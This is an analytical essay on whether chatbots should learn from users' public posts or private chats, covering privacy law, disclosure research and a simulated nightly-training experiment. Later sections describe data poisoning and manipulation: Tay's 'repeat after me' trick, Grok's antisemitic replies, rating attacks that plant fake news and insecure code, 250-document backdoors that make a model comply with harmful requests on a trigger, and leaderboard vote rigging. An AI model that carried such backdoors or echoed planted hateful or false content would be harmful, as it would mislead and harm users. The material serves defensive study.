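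One objection to Nissenbaum's theory is that norms change. If everyone learns that X trains Grok on public posts, people will come to expect it, and it will no longer seem to violate a norm. Companies could then make a practice acceptable simply by continuing it. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the purposes and values of the setting it enters. A translation bot that learns from public corrections might pass this test. It's harder to see how a support group for psychiatric patients would benefit from a model learning from its members' posts, even if anyone could view the group's page.

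The theory suggests some practical limits, such as leaving out posts about identifiable private individuals and posts from support groups. Most of what people write in public, including corrections to a bot's translation, would remain available for training. These limits are imprecise because the theory has no exact rule for sorting posts and a company can't ask about the history of every sentence.

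### How the law treats each channel

King and colleagues explain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers both public posts and private chats, and that a company needs a legal basis to use either. Companies usually claim a "legitimate interest", which allows them to process data for their business if this doesn't seriously harm people's rights. California's law gives people rights over their chats but excludes most publicly available information, including social media profiles, so someone who posts about the hospital on a public profile has much less protection than someone who tells a chatbot.

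Part of the dispute over private chats in Europe is about what companies must tell users. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must inform people before it passes their data to anyone else, even if the recipient can't identify them. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore had to tell Europeans about its reviewers when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote them. But the case concerned an EU banking agency, not a chatbot company.

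For public posts, regulators have considered expectations like those Nissenbaum describes. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a legitimate interest can justify training in some cases. It told regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, given the context in which they shared the data and whether they knew it was online.

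In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Because the request was urgent, the court made only a preliminary assessment of the law. It accepted Meta's legitimate interest and noted that search engines could already find the posts. Under contextual integrity, the search engine argument would be weak, since people who expect a search engine to find a post may not expect a model to learn from it.

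X faced more resistance. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took it to court in August 2024 for training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August that year. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into the use of such posts to train Grok. X separately suspended training on data from its agent, Grok Bot.

In the US, the main dispute about X concerns a Federal Trade Commission order from 2022, when the company was still called Twitter. Tech Times explains that Twitter had collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure people's accounts, then used them to target advertising. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty and accepted years of federal oversight of its privacy practices. X now wants the order to end at the end of 2026, 16 years early. It argues that the people responsible have left, that compliance costs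 millions of dollars and that removing the order is critical to American leadership in AI.

The commission took public comments until July 2, 2026, and was due to vote after that. The order hasn't stopped X from training Grok on Americans' posts by default, so ending it would mainly remove outside supervision of how X handles their data. The original offence is a good example of the harm Nissenbaum describes, because Twitter used people's information in a way they hadn't agreed to when they provided it.

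## Whether people say what they mean in each channel

People may change what they write if they worry about who will read it, which affects the model as well as their privacy. Supporters of private chats expect users to be franker when only the provider can see them, while those who favor public channels expect people to take more care when strangers may read their words. But even a frank and careful user can teach a model something false if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

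### Sincere, informed and representative feedback

Feedback is sincere if the user means it, informed if the user could tell whether the answer was good, and representative if other people with the same request would agree. It can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Feedback can be sincere, informed or representative without being either of the other two. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to have a knee operation only while the moon is waning, and the user, who believes in astrology, thanks it. The thanks are sincere, but the user can't judge the medical advice, and most patients would object to it. A lawyer on X might know that Grok has summarised a court ruling correctly, but call the summary rubbish because followers enjoy jokes about AI. The lawyer is informed but insincere, and most people who wanted a summary would disagree. Someone else might click the thumbs-up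 on a packing list without reading it, just to close the rating box. If most users would like the list, that click happens to be representative.

Privacy mainly makes feedback more sincere. It doesn't give users knowledge they lack, so it wouldn't help the tenant read Portuguese. Bystanders in a public thread can make feedback better informed because they may know more than the person who asked. Neither channel makes feedback representative, because that depends on who takes part. A company can set aside unusual preferences afterwards, as SLIFT does, but it can't extract knowledge from feedback if the user never had it.

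### What people admit when nobody is watching

The best evidence on sincerity comes from surveys about sensitive subjects. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services* describes Jones and Forrest's finding that women reported more abortions when they filled in a form themselves than in a personal interview. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites similar results for alcohol, drugs and numbers of sexual partners. Researchers usually treat the higher figures as a sign of more honest answers, because people have little reason to invent such things.

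Turner and colleagues developed a technique in which the interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is still in the room and someone will eventually read the sheet. This suggests people mind immediate judgement more than a later, unseen reader. If that holds for chatbots, contractors who read chats weeks later may inhibit users less than followers who can reply at once.

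Weisband and Kiesler combined the results of earlier studies and found that people also disclosed more to a computer than through traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. They attributed this partly to "an illusion of privacy".

Gratch and colleagues tested whether believing that a person is watching matters by itself. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated figure on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the figure, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. A person did control the figure in some of the interviews, independently of what participants were told. The researchers excluded people who hadn't believed the description and sessions in which the operator had found out which description the participant heard, which left 154 people.

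People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed more sadness, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies. Who actually controlled the figure they talked to affected only how usable they found the system.

Sundar and colleagues found that people were more likely to disclose information to a chatbot than to a human because they thought a machine would handle it more securely, according to *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024). Some of the frankness in private chats may depend on a mistaken belief and could decline as more people learn about human reviewers. In *The Typing Cure* (2024), an interview study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, one participant discussed common problems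 such as feeling overwhelmed with a chatbot but held back more personal ones. She feared that if she ever held a public position, someone might find her chats and stigmatise her for having harmed herself.

People don't always disclose more to a machine, though. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) found that people disclosed most to the most human-like chatbot, the opposite of its hypothesis. Participants answered in private and without supervision, which may have made all of them more open. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that claimed to remember its users with one that acted like a stranger each time. People who discussed emotions in the first session felt more comfortable with the chatbot that acted like a stranger. When the first session was about facts, this difference disappeared, and people enjoyed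 the familiar chatbot more.

These findings apply better to what people ask a chatbot than to how they rate its answers. An interviewer's presence discourages people from admitting to an abortion, but the tenant has no reason to be ashamed of correcting a date. With an audience, people would therefore mostly avoid whole conversations about embarrassing problems, and any corrections they would have made in those conversations would be lost too.

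### Opinions people hide in public

The economist Timur Kuran studied how people misstate opinions, as well as facts about themselves. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one doesn't hold because of social pressure. Kuran argues that people weigh the outcome they want, the effect on their reputation and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. One voice rarely changes the outcome of a large public dispute, so concern for reputation often determines what people say. Others then mistake the false opinion for a real one and feel more pressure to agree. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including their opponents.

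The theory applies best to political arguments on a social network where people use their own names. If they praise or attack Grok's answer with their followers in mind, a model trained on their replies would learn which opinions are safe to express. Community Notes looks for agreement between opposing groups, but this wouldn't correct the problem if there were an opinion both groups were afraid to express. The theory applies less to pseudonymous posts, and hardly at all to a question about a date in a letter.

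People may also behave differently because they know they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They told some players that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These players changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. They kept playing this way in a later round, after learning that their choices would no longer train the AI.

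*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, and didn't ask players about their motives. Players gave up real money when they rejected an unfair offer, so rejecting one was more than a gesture. A notice that chats will "improve the model" might similarly lead users, even in a private chat, to reward the answer they think an AI should give everyone when another would have been more useful to them.

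No published experiment appears to have given the same chatbot to randomly chosen groups and varied only whether strangers could read the conversations. Gratch and colleagues came closest, but they changed two things at once, because participants who believed a person was watching also believed they were talking to that person.

A company could run the missing experiment by telling a random half of its volunteers that their chats would appear on a public page, then comparing how the two halves rated answers of known quality. It would also have to count the people who left after hearing about the page, since those who stay may be the least inhibited.

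### Published chats compared with private ones

Without that experiment, the best available comparison is between chats whose users agreed to publication and chats that only a provider could see. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked people to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm their consent before chatting. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations at OpenAI. Language models removed personal details and classified the messages, so no researcher read them.

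| | WildChat | OpenAI's study of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Users | Anyone, without an account | Logged-in users on consumer plans |
| What researchers classified | Opening messages in English | One message per conversation |
| Writing | 61.9% | 36%, falling to 24% |
| Factual questions or seeking information | 6.3% | 14%, rising to 24% |
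| Programming | 6.7% | 4.2% |

At least one of two automated tools flagged 10.5 per cent of WildChat users' messages as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's tool flagged was sexual. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat. By contrast, 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent concerned games and role play. From these figures alone, one might conclude that people are more open when they expect publication.

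But the two groups differ in too many other ways. WildChat offered free access to GPT-4 without an account, so its users could be public and anonymous at the same time. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that this may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT and people who wanted to test the model's limits. About a quarter of the users were in Russia or China. A few people also account for a lot of the data. One text designed to get around the model's safety rules appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

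OpenAI's sample is also incomplete, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of training, deleted conversations, banned accounts and anyone who gave an age under 18. These exclusions probably removed many of the most embarrassing or offensive chats. The researchers also checked their classifiers against human judgement on WildChat, so they could have missed errors that occur mainly in private chats.

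Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison of WildChat with Copilot is fairer, because they used the same classifiers on both sets of chats. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 per cent of WildChat conversations and 3.5 per cent of Copilot's. The large number of heavy users in WildChat therefore can't explain the whole difference, but free access, anonymity and the expectation of publication could still explain it.

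They also found that Copilot users changed little over time. Light and heavy users already differed in their first conversations, and most of the change in overall use came from new users with different habits. Moving a chatbot from a private app to a social network could therefore greatly change its training data by attracting different people, even if no individual behaved differently.

### What praise and complaints mean

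Users' reactions also look very different in the two sources. Praise is rare in WildChat, and *WildReward* (2026) classified 17 per cent of 10,000 follow-up messages there as negative. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's classifier found more than four satisfied reactions for every dissatisfied one by July 2025. The difference may have little to do with the audience, since the models had improved and OpenAI has not published the classifier's instructions.

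Satisfaction with ChatGPT also varied by subject. Satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help. One possible reason is that users can quickly see when code fails but may not learn for months that advice about a relationship was bad. If so, training on satisfaction alone could reward answers in the subjects where users are least able to check them.

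Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that the meaning of praise also depended on who gave it. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, perhaps because users were pleased when the model handled a difficult task well. In LMSYS, where some users praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks, the requests that led to praise were the worst written. A company that treated praise as the same signal in both datasets would learn bad habits from LMSYS along with good ones from WildChat.

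The simplest way to train on such reactions is to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Liu and colleagues did this with the small model Vicuna-7B. Its score on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with reactions from WildChat and to 21.3 with reactions from LMSYS. Another model, Mistral-7B, improved.

Training Vicuna on a stronger model's rewrites of WildChat answers that users had criticised worked better, but letting the stronger model see the complaints lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

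Some of the noise came from the software that classified the feedback. In conversations Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, it correctly sorted only 55 per cent of messages into praise, complaint or neither. Users can also complain when a model is right, such as when it correctly refuses a request. But refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the answers Liu and colleagues sampled, so they can't explain most complaints.

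### A model that learned every night

Misread feedback can do more damage when each update builds on the last. In an experiment published in November 2026, Kongsilp had small models work during the day and trained them each night on some of that day's work. The models were Qwen3 versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. The experiment included 127 runs, some lasting a year, and computer programs played all the users.

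In most runs, the model shopped in an artificial online store. It handled 30 requests a day, and the simulated customer reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts the model should learn from. Regular exams scored the model out of 100 on 50 other requests.

Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge. The oracle had access to how well each purchase matched the request. The stated verdict was a fixed rule that was given the type of reaction the simulated customer had chosen, so it could not misinterpret the reaction. For two others, the model judged its own work, with or without the customer's words. The feedback sense was a separate model that received the request and the customer's reaction but not the result. Kongsilp built three versions of it and tested the later ones on more realistic customers, who sometimes gave up politely or moved on without comment.

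| Judge | Simulated customer | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Plain | 14.2 |
| Oracle | Plain | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 |
| Model alone | Plain | 27.0 |
| Model with the customer's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| Feedback sense, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Feedback sense, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Feedback sense, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. Those working alone averaged 55 after one week and half that after two. In five runs of a year each, models that also had the customer's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

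The five runs behind the average for version 2 of the feedback sense ended very differently. Two finished close to the oracle's score, while three collapsed to 3 or below after the first night and never recovered. In one of the failures that led to these collapses, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The customer knew there were no loafers but politely acknowledged the effort, leaving with the words "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The feedback sense gave this the highest possible score, so the model trained on a failed attempt.

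Version 3 first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups as approval, compared with 15.8 per cent for version 2. Four of its five runs stayed close to the oracle for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with the oracle's 20. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined, because some earlier runs held their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons.

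Kongsilp then tried version 3 in a customer service test where the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that customers can't see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The feedback sense interpreted the thanks correctly, but the customer was wrong about the result. Mistakes like this explain why, in 80 per cent of its lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

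After 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Misplaced thanks explain only part of the drop, because the success rate of models that learned from true outcomes also fell, from 23 to 13 per cent. These models got most of their correct lessons from airline tasks and became worse at other work. On airline tasks, learning from true outcomes raised success from 28 to 35 per cent, while learning from customers' reactions lowered it from 25 to 2 per cent.

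Across 97 shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons in the first 14 days tended to have lower final scores. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.81, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model can only produce more failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a feedback sense learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

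This experiment's main weakness is its simulated users, because real people may be more or less polite. Kongsilp wrote the shopping customers' behaviour and designed version 3 after seeing how those customers had misled version 2. The task was also narrow, since the models mostly learned to complete a purchase and a collapse meant they stopped buying. Subtler skills might not disappear so suddenly.

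Each update to a large shared model would include reactions from many people, so one polite customer wouldn't make it collapse. However, averaging only removes errors in different directions. If most customers thank an agent for cancelling flights that are still booked, adding more customers will make the same error look more certain. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or repeating a request. An airline could also check its own database before training on the customers' thanks. Making the conversation public would help much less, because bystanders can't see the booking either.

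## How groups or single users can steer a model that learns from them

Data poisoning means deliberately supplying training data or ratings to change what a model learns. People may do this to spread a false claim, sell something, embarrass the company or just entertain their friends. Users can also mislead a model by accident, as when a customer thanks an agent for cancelling a flight that is still booked.

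Suppose a property company wants a chatbot to tell tenants that they can't appeal a notice to leave. In private chats, its employees could ask about notices and give a thumbs-up to every answer that discourages an appeal. The company would have to pay them, and it couldn't see any effect until a new version of the model came out. In a public thread, the company could argue with a bot's replies, and landlords who liked the idea might join in for free. They could see which wording worked and copy it immediately. But tenants' groups could also read the thread and would have good reason to complain.

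Public attacks are therefore probably easier to organise and copy, while outsiders are less likely to notice private ones. But people can also share tricks for private chats elsewhere. In WildChat, for instance, many people sent the same text to get around ChatGPT's safety rules.

A provider can defend against manipulation through both private chats and public interactions by identifying connected accounts. For private chats, it may know each account's device, payment card and chat history. A social network has similar records on its own users, but a company that copies posts or shared chats from another site may have only a username. Privacy measures can also make connected accounts harder to find. Google and Anthropic unlink some chats from users' accounts, so they would have to look for connections before doing that.

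### Tay and the crowd on Twitter

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft put an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay imitated a 19-year-old girl, and Microsoft promised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes the trick behind many of these tweets. One user tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark, but the bot declined to comment. The user then started a "repeat after me" game, and Tay posted the remark. This user had joined in after seeing other people manipulate the bot, and word also spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. People on 4chan had already been trying to provoke Tay for almost six hours, with little success, when someone apparently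 posted instructions there about five minutes after a Twitter user discovered the command. These people took part without being paid, and the offensive tweets made more people aware of the trick.

Microsoft explained very little. On the day after the launch it said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", according to Fortune (2016). The next day its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a critical oversight but did not say what it was. Microsoft also declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2016).

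Many of the nastiest tweets by the chatbot Tay were copies of what users had typed, according to a press report preserved by the AI Incident Database. A bot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything, so these copied tweets don't show that users corrupted its training. But people often cite Tay as a case of such corruption. PromptRiskDB, for example, reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which states that users skewed Tay's dataset and that the bot then repeated their language to innocent people.

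Other tweets are harder to explain. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay may have picked this up from users that day, but it could also have come from text that Microsoft had collected before the launch. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you". That could describe something like a memory feature, which would not have changed the bot's behaviour towards strangers. Tay is therefore good evidence that a crowd can quickly copy a trick in public, but it doesn't show that the crowd changed a shared model's weights.

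The audience probably mattered as well as the software. Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without anything comparable happening, according to BuzzFeed News, and the Chinese one, Xiaoice, had 40 million users.

### Grok's 16 hours in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies to people on X, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had accidentally restored some old instructions. The instructions were to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, keep its replies engaging and not worry about offending politically correct people.

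To find the cause, xAI removed or changed parts of the instructions and watched what happened. It concluded that because of these lines, Grok tended to continue in the spirit of earlier posts in a thread, including antisemitic and other hateful ones, when it should have refused. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended Grok's replies. The company then removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

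In its apology for Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. It repeated this in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. If xAI is right, users steered Grok through its context without changing the shared weights, so the company could fix the problem by changing the instructions. If training on the same posts had changed the weights, xAI would have had to restore an older version or retrain the model.

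This explanation calls for some caution, partly because outsiders can't check it without access to xAI's systems. The first statement on Grok's account, quoted by DW, thanked X's users for helping the company "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". That statement is hard to reconcile with the later explanation, though it was posted before xAI had finished investigating. Users were also only part of the cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how xAI had told Grok a few days earlier not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Some of the Nazi references also appeared without anyone asking for them.

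The episode is clearer evidence that outsiders notice problems in a public channel. X users and the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, complained while the replies were still appearing. The company froze Grok's public account that evening, although people could still talk to the bot in private, according to KEYT. If the fault had affected only private chats, each user would have seen a single strange conversation, and people would probably have taken longer to recognise a pattern.

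Public posts can later become training data. Unless X filters out the threads from July 8, hateful text that was once only in Grok's context could also influence its weights.

In June 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, publicly asked users to help train Grok by posting things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Anyone with a false belief to promote could contribute for free. But because the replies were public rather than submitted through a private form, journalists could also read them and point out the false ones before xAI used them. It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of the replies.

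### What one person's ratings can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a hostile user's ratings enter training, which the Tay and Grok cases don't show. Like an ordinary user, the attacker could write prompts and rate answers, but couldn't write the answers or access the training system.

The researchers mixed this attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The table gives the share of answers after training that contained what the attacker wanted.

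| What the attacker promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | Little or no effect |
| Fake financial news | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, Zephyr chose the false claim about the animal 5 per cent of the time. It chose the fake news 34 per cent of the time, because small models often guess badly about financial events. Even when Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the fake news 73 per cent of the time. The attacks barely changed its score on a short general knowledge test, so a company that checked only its model's overall ability could easily miss them.

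The results for open questions matter more for most users, who don't give a chatbot two answers to choose from. Attacks on facts mostly failed on these questions, even when up to 40 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary experiment where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16 per cent of answers, but one person would have trouble supplying half of a large company's feedback. So the property company might get a model to choose its claim over another answer without getting it to mislead many tenants.

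The insecure code is more worrying, because the model wrote it in 60 per cent of its own solutions. The code worked, but it skipped the check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suspect that feedback can strengthen a model's existing habit more easily than it can replace something the model has learned. If so, an attacker could more easily make a chatbot recommend one of several real law firms than make it invent a law.

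The training method also made a large difference. The main results used a method that learns from separate thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. With direct preference tuning instead, the false claim appeared in 11 per cent of two-choice answers and 5 per cent of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but 11 per cent is far below the 65 per cent in the main results.

The experiments used only open models with 7 billion weights, and commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders can't see. The clean examples came from a general collection of rated answers, which presumably contained nothing about the invented animal and so nothing to contradict the attacker. On a popular question, such as whether tenants can appeal, many honest users would reward the right answer. An attacker would meet less resistance on a rare subject, such as the dose of a drug that few people ask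 about.

### Why 250 examples may be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of examples an attacker needs may hardly grow with the size of the training set. Having far more honest users than attackers may therefore not protect a large service. If an attack instead needed a fixed 1 per cent of the training data, an attacker would need 100 examples in a set of 10,000 but a million in a set of 100 million.

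The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Here the trigger made the model write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

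The team then tested fine-tuning, which is closer to how a deployed model learns from users. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

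Clean data dilutes an attack only if it teaches the model something different about the same situation. An ordinary document almost never contains the trigger, so even a hundred times as many don't teach the model to ignore it. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, in which honest ratings mostly push the weights in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect of the attacker's ratings. Averaging over many users therefore protects less than differential privacy, which caps how much any one account can change the model.

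Souly and colleagues also found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used to make each small change to the weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive changes to learn the behaviour. If so, a service that updates its model often might give a patient attacker enough of these changes, though the researchers did not test repeated updates from live users.

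These attackers had more power than someone clicking a thumbs-up, because they wrote complete training examples. The closest equivalent is writing public posts that a company trains its model to imitate. Users could have similar power through private chats if the company trains on their messages as raw text. An attacker has much less control when labelers write the answers, as OpenAI described in 2022.

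The study's backdoors were also simple, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the behaviours as low-stakes. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, or whether a subtler behaviour, such as slanted legal advice, would take more examples.

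Backdoors weaken one advantage of public channels. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, people who talk to the finished model are unlikely to notice anything. They would have a better chance of finding the backdoor in the training data, where 250 posts containing the same odd phrase might stand out. Outsiders can search that data if it is public, but only the provider can search private chats.

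### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

Public rankings of AI models suggest how much work an attack on ratings requires. Visitors to Chatbot Arena see answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by their wins and losses. A vote there doesn't train a model by itself, but it has the same form as the comparisons between answers used in RLHF. Companies also have a motive to improve their own models' positions.

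*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could promote a chosen model or push down its competitors in a simulated version of Chatbot Arena. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that just hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. It used the site's historical records of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, so the attackers' votes were a tiny fraction of the total.

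The second attack took fewer comparisons because it didn't depend on the target model appearing. If the site chose all 129 models equally often, each would appear in about 1 in 65 comparisons, so someone who voted only on the target would have to go through some 6,500 comparisons to cast 100 votes. But a model's rank also depends on its rivals' ratings. An attacker can vote against the model just above the target whenever that model appears, or change rivals' ratings indirectly by voting on other models, so nearly every comparison is useful.

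A provider that trains on ratings might face the same problem. The property company's employees could downvote good answers from tenants' organisations as well as upvote bad advice, and a search for accounts that praise one false claim would miss them.

Both papers date from January 2025, and Chatbot Arena may have changed its defences since. At the time, it already used bot protection, limits on voting speed and software to detect malicious users. Its developers were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The first paper estimated that such measures would make attacks substantially more expensive. The second tried several defences and concluded that the site still needed stronger ones.

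These defences mostly raise the cost of creating many false voters. They do less against a crowd of real people who each cast a few dishonest votes, and a public channel can attract such a crowd for free. Most chatbot companies already ask users to log in, so they have more information about who is voting than a site that allows anonymous votes.

### Judging users as well as their messages

A provider that can tell which messages came from the same person can use that person's record to decide whether to trust them. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), training a small program to recognise harmful messages. Simulated users supplied messages labelled safe or harmful. Half of these users were honest and half were trolls. On BlenderBot 3's public website, Meta classed a smaller share, 30 per cent of conversations,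 as adversarial.

Their most successful method splits the messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. After repeating this for every part, it removes all the messages of any user whose labels differ from the predictions too often. It then removes individual suspicious labels from the remaining users. This second step matters because the trolls in the main test gave truthful labels about a fifth of the time, and honest users can make mistakes.

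The table gives the final program's error rate, with safe and harmful messages counting equally.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Judging messages only | Judging users and messages | Removing trolls' data perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually gave the wrong label | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Usually gave the wrong label, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Marked everything as safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
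| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only harmful messages, marked as safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

A user's record was very informative against most trolls. Removing whole users without checking the remaining messages worked less well, with a 23 per cent error rate in the main test. When there were no trolls, the combined method raised the error rate from 4 to 5 per cent, so it did little harm to honest feedback.

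In the last row of the table, filtering made the final program worse than if Meta had trusted everyone. The trolls in that row sent harmful messages that contained no obvious insults and always marked them as safe. No honest user in the data had labelled such messages correctly, so the classifier had nothing reliable to compare the trolls' labels with. A false dose for a rarely used drug could get through for much the same reason, if only attackers rated answers about it.

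Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler version on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. It gives each message this score:

trust = α × score of this message + (1 − α) × average score of the user's other messages

Suppose α is 0.5 and the system removes messages with a combined score below 0.5. A message that scores 0.6 stays if the user's other messages average 0.9, because its combined score is 0.75. The system removes the same message if the others average 0.2, because its combined score is then 0.4. The researchers tested this method on 527 messages from 81 conversations that paid workers had checked. Combining the scores identified poor messages better than judging each message alone.

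The main experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per user, and trained a program to classify messages, not a chatbot to write them. Ju and colleagues also left open whether errors would grow over repeated rounds of training. Judging users by their record is still a useful idea, but these figures don't show how well it would protect a current chatbot.

In a public channel, other users could do some of this work, as Wikipedia's editors do when they undo vandalism. Ju and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it. Volunteers could also supply the correct labels that a filter lacks, if someone who knows the subject happens to be reading.

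A careful attacker would try to keep any single account from building up a record. If ten accounts split 250 poisoned examples evenly, each would send 25, which is enough for a filter to notice a pattern. If 250 accounts sent one each, the filter would have nothing to compare unless the provider could link the accounts through their devices, payments or timing. The provider could make accounts harder to create by requiring a phone number, but that might deter someone who wanted to ask about a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

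## What happens when a shared model is trained on users' reactions

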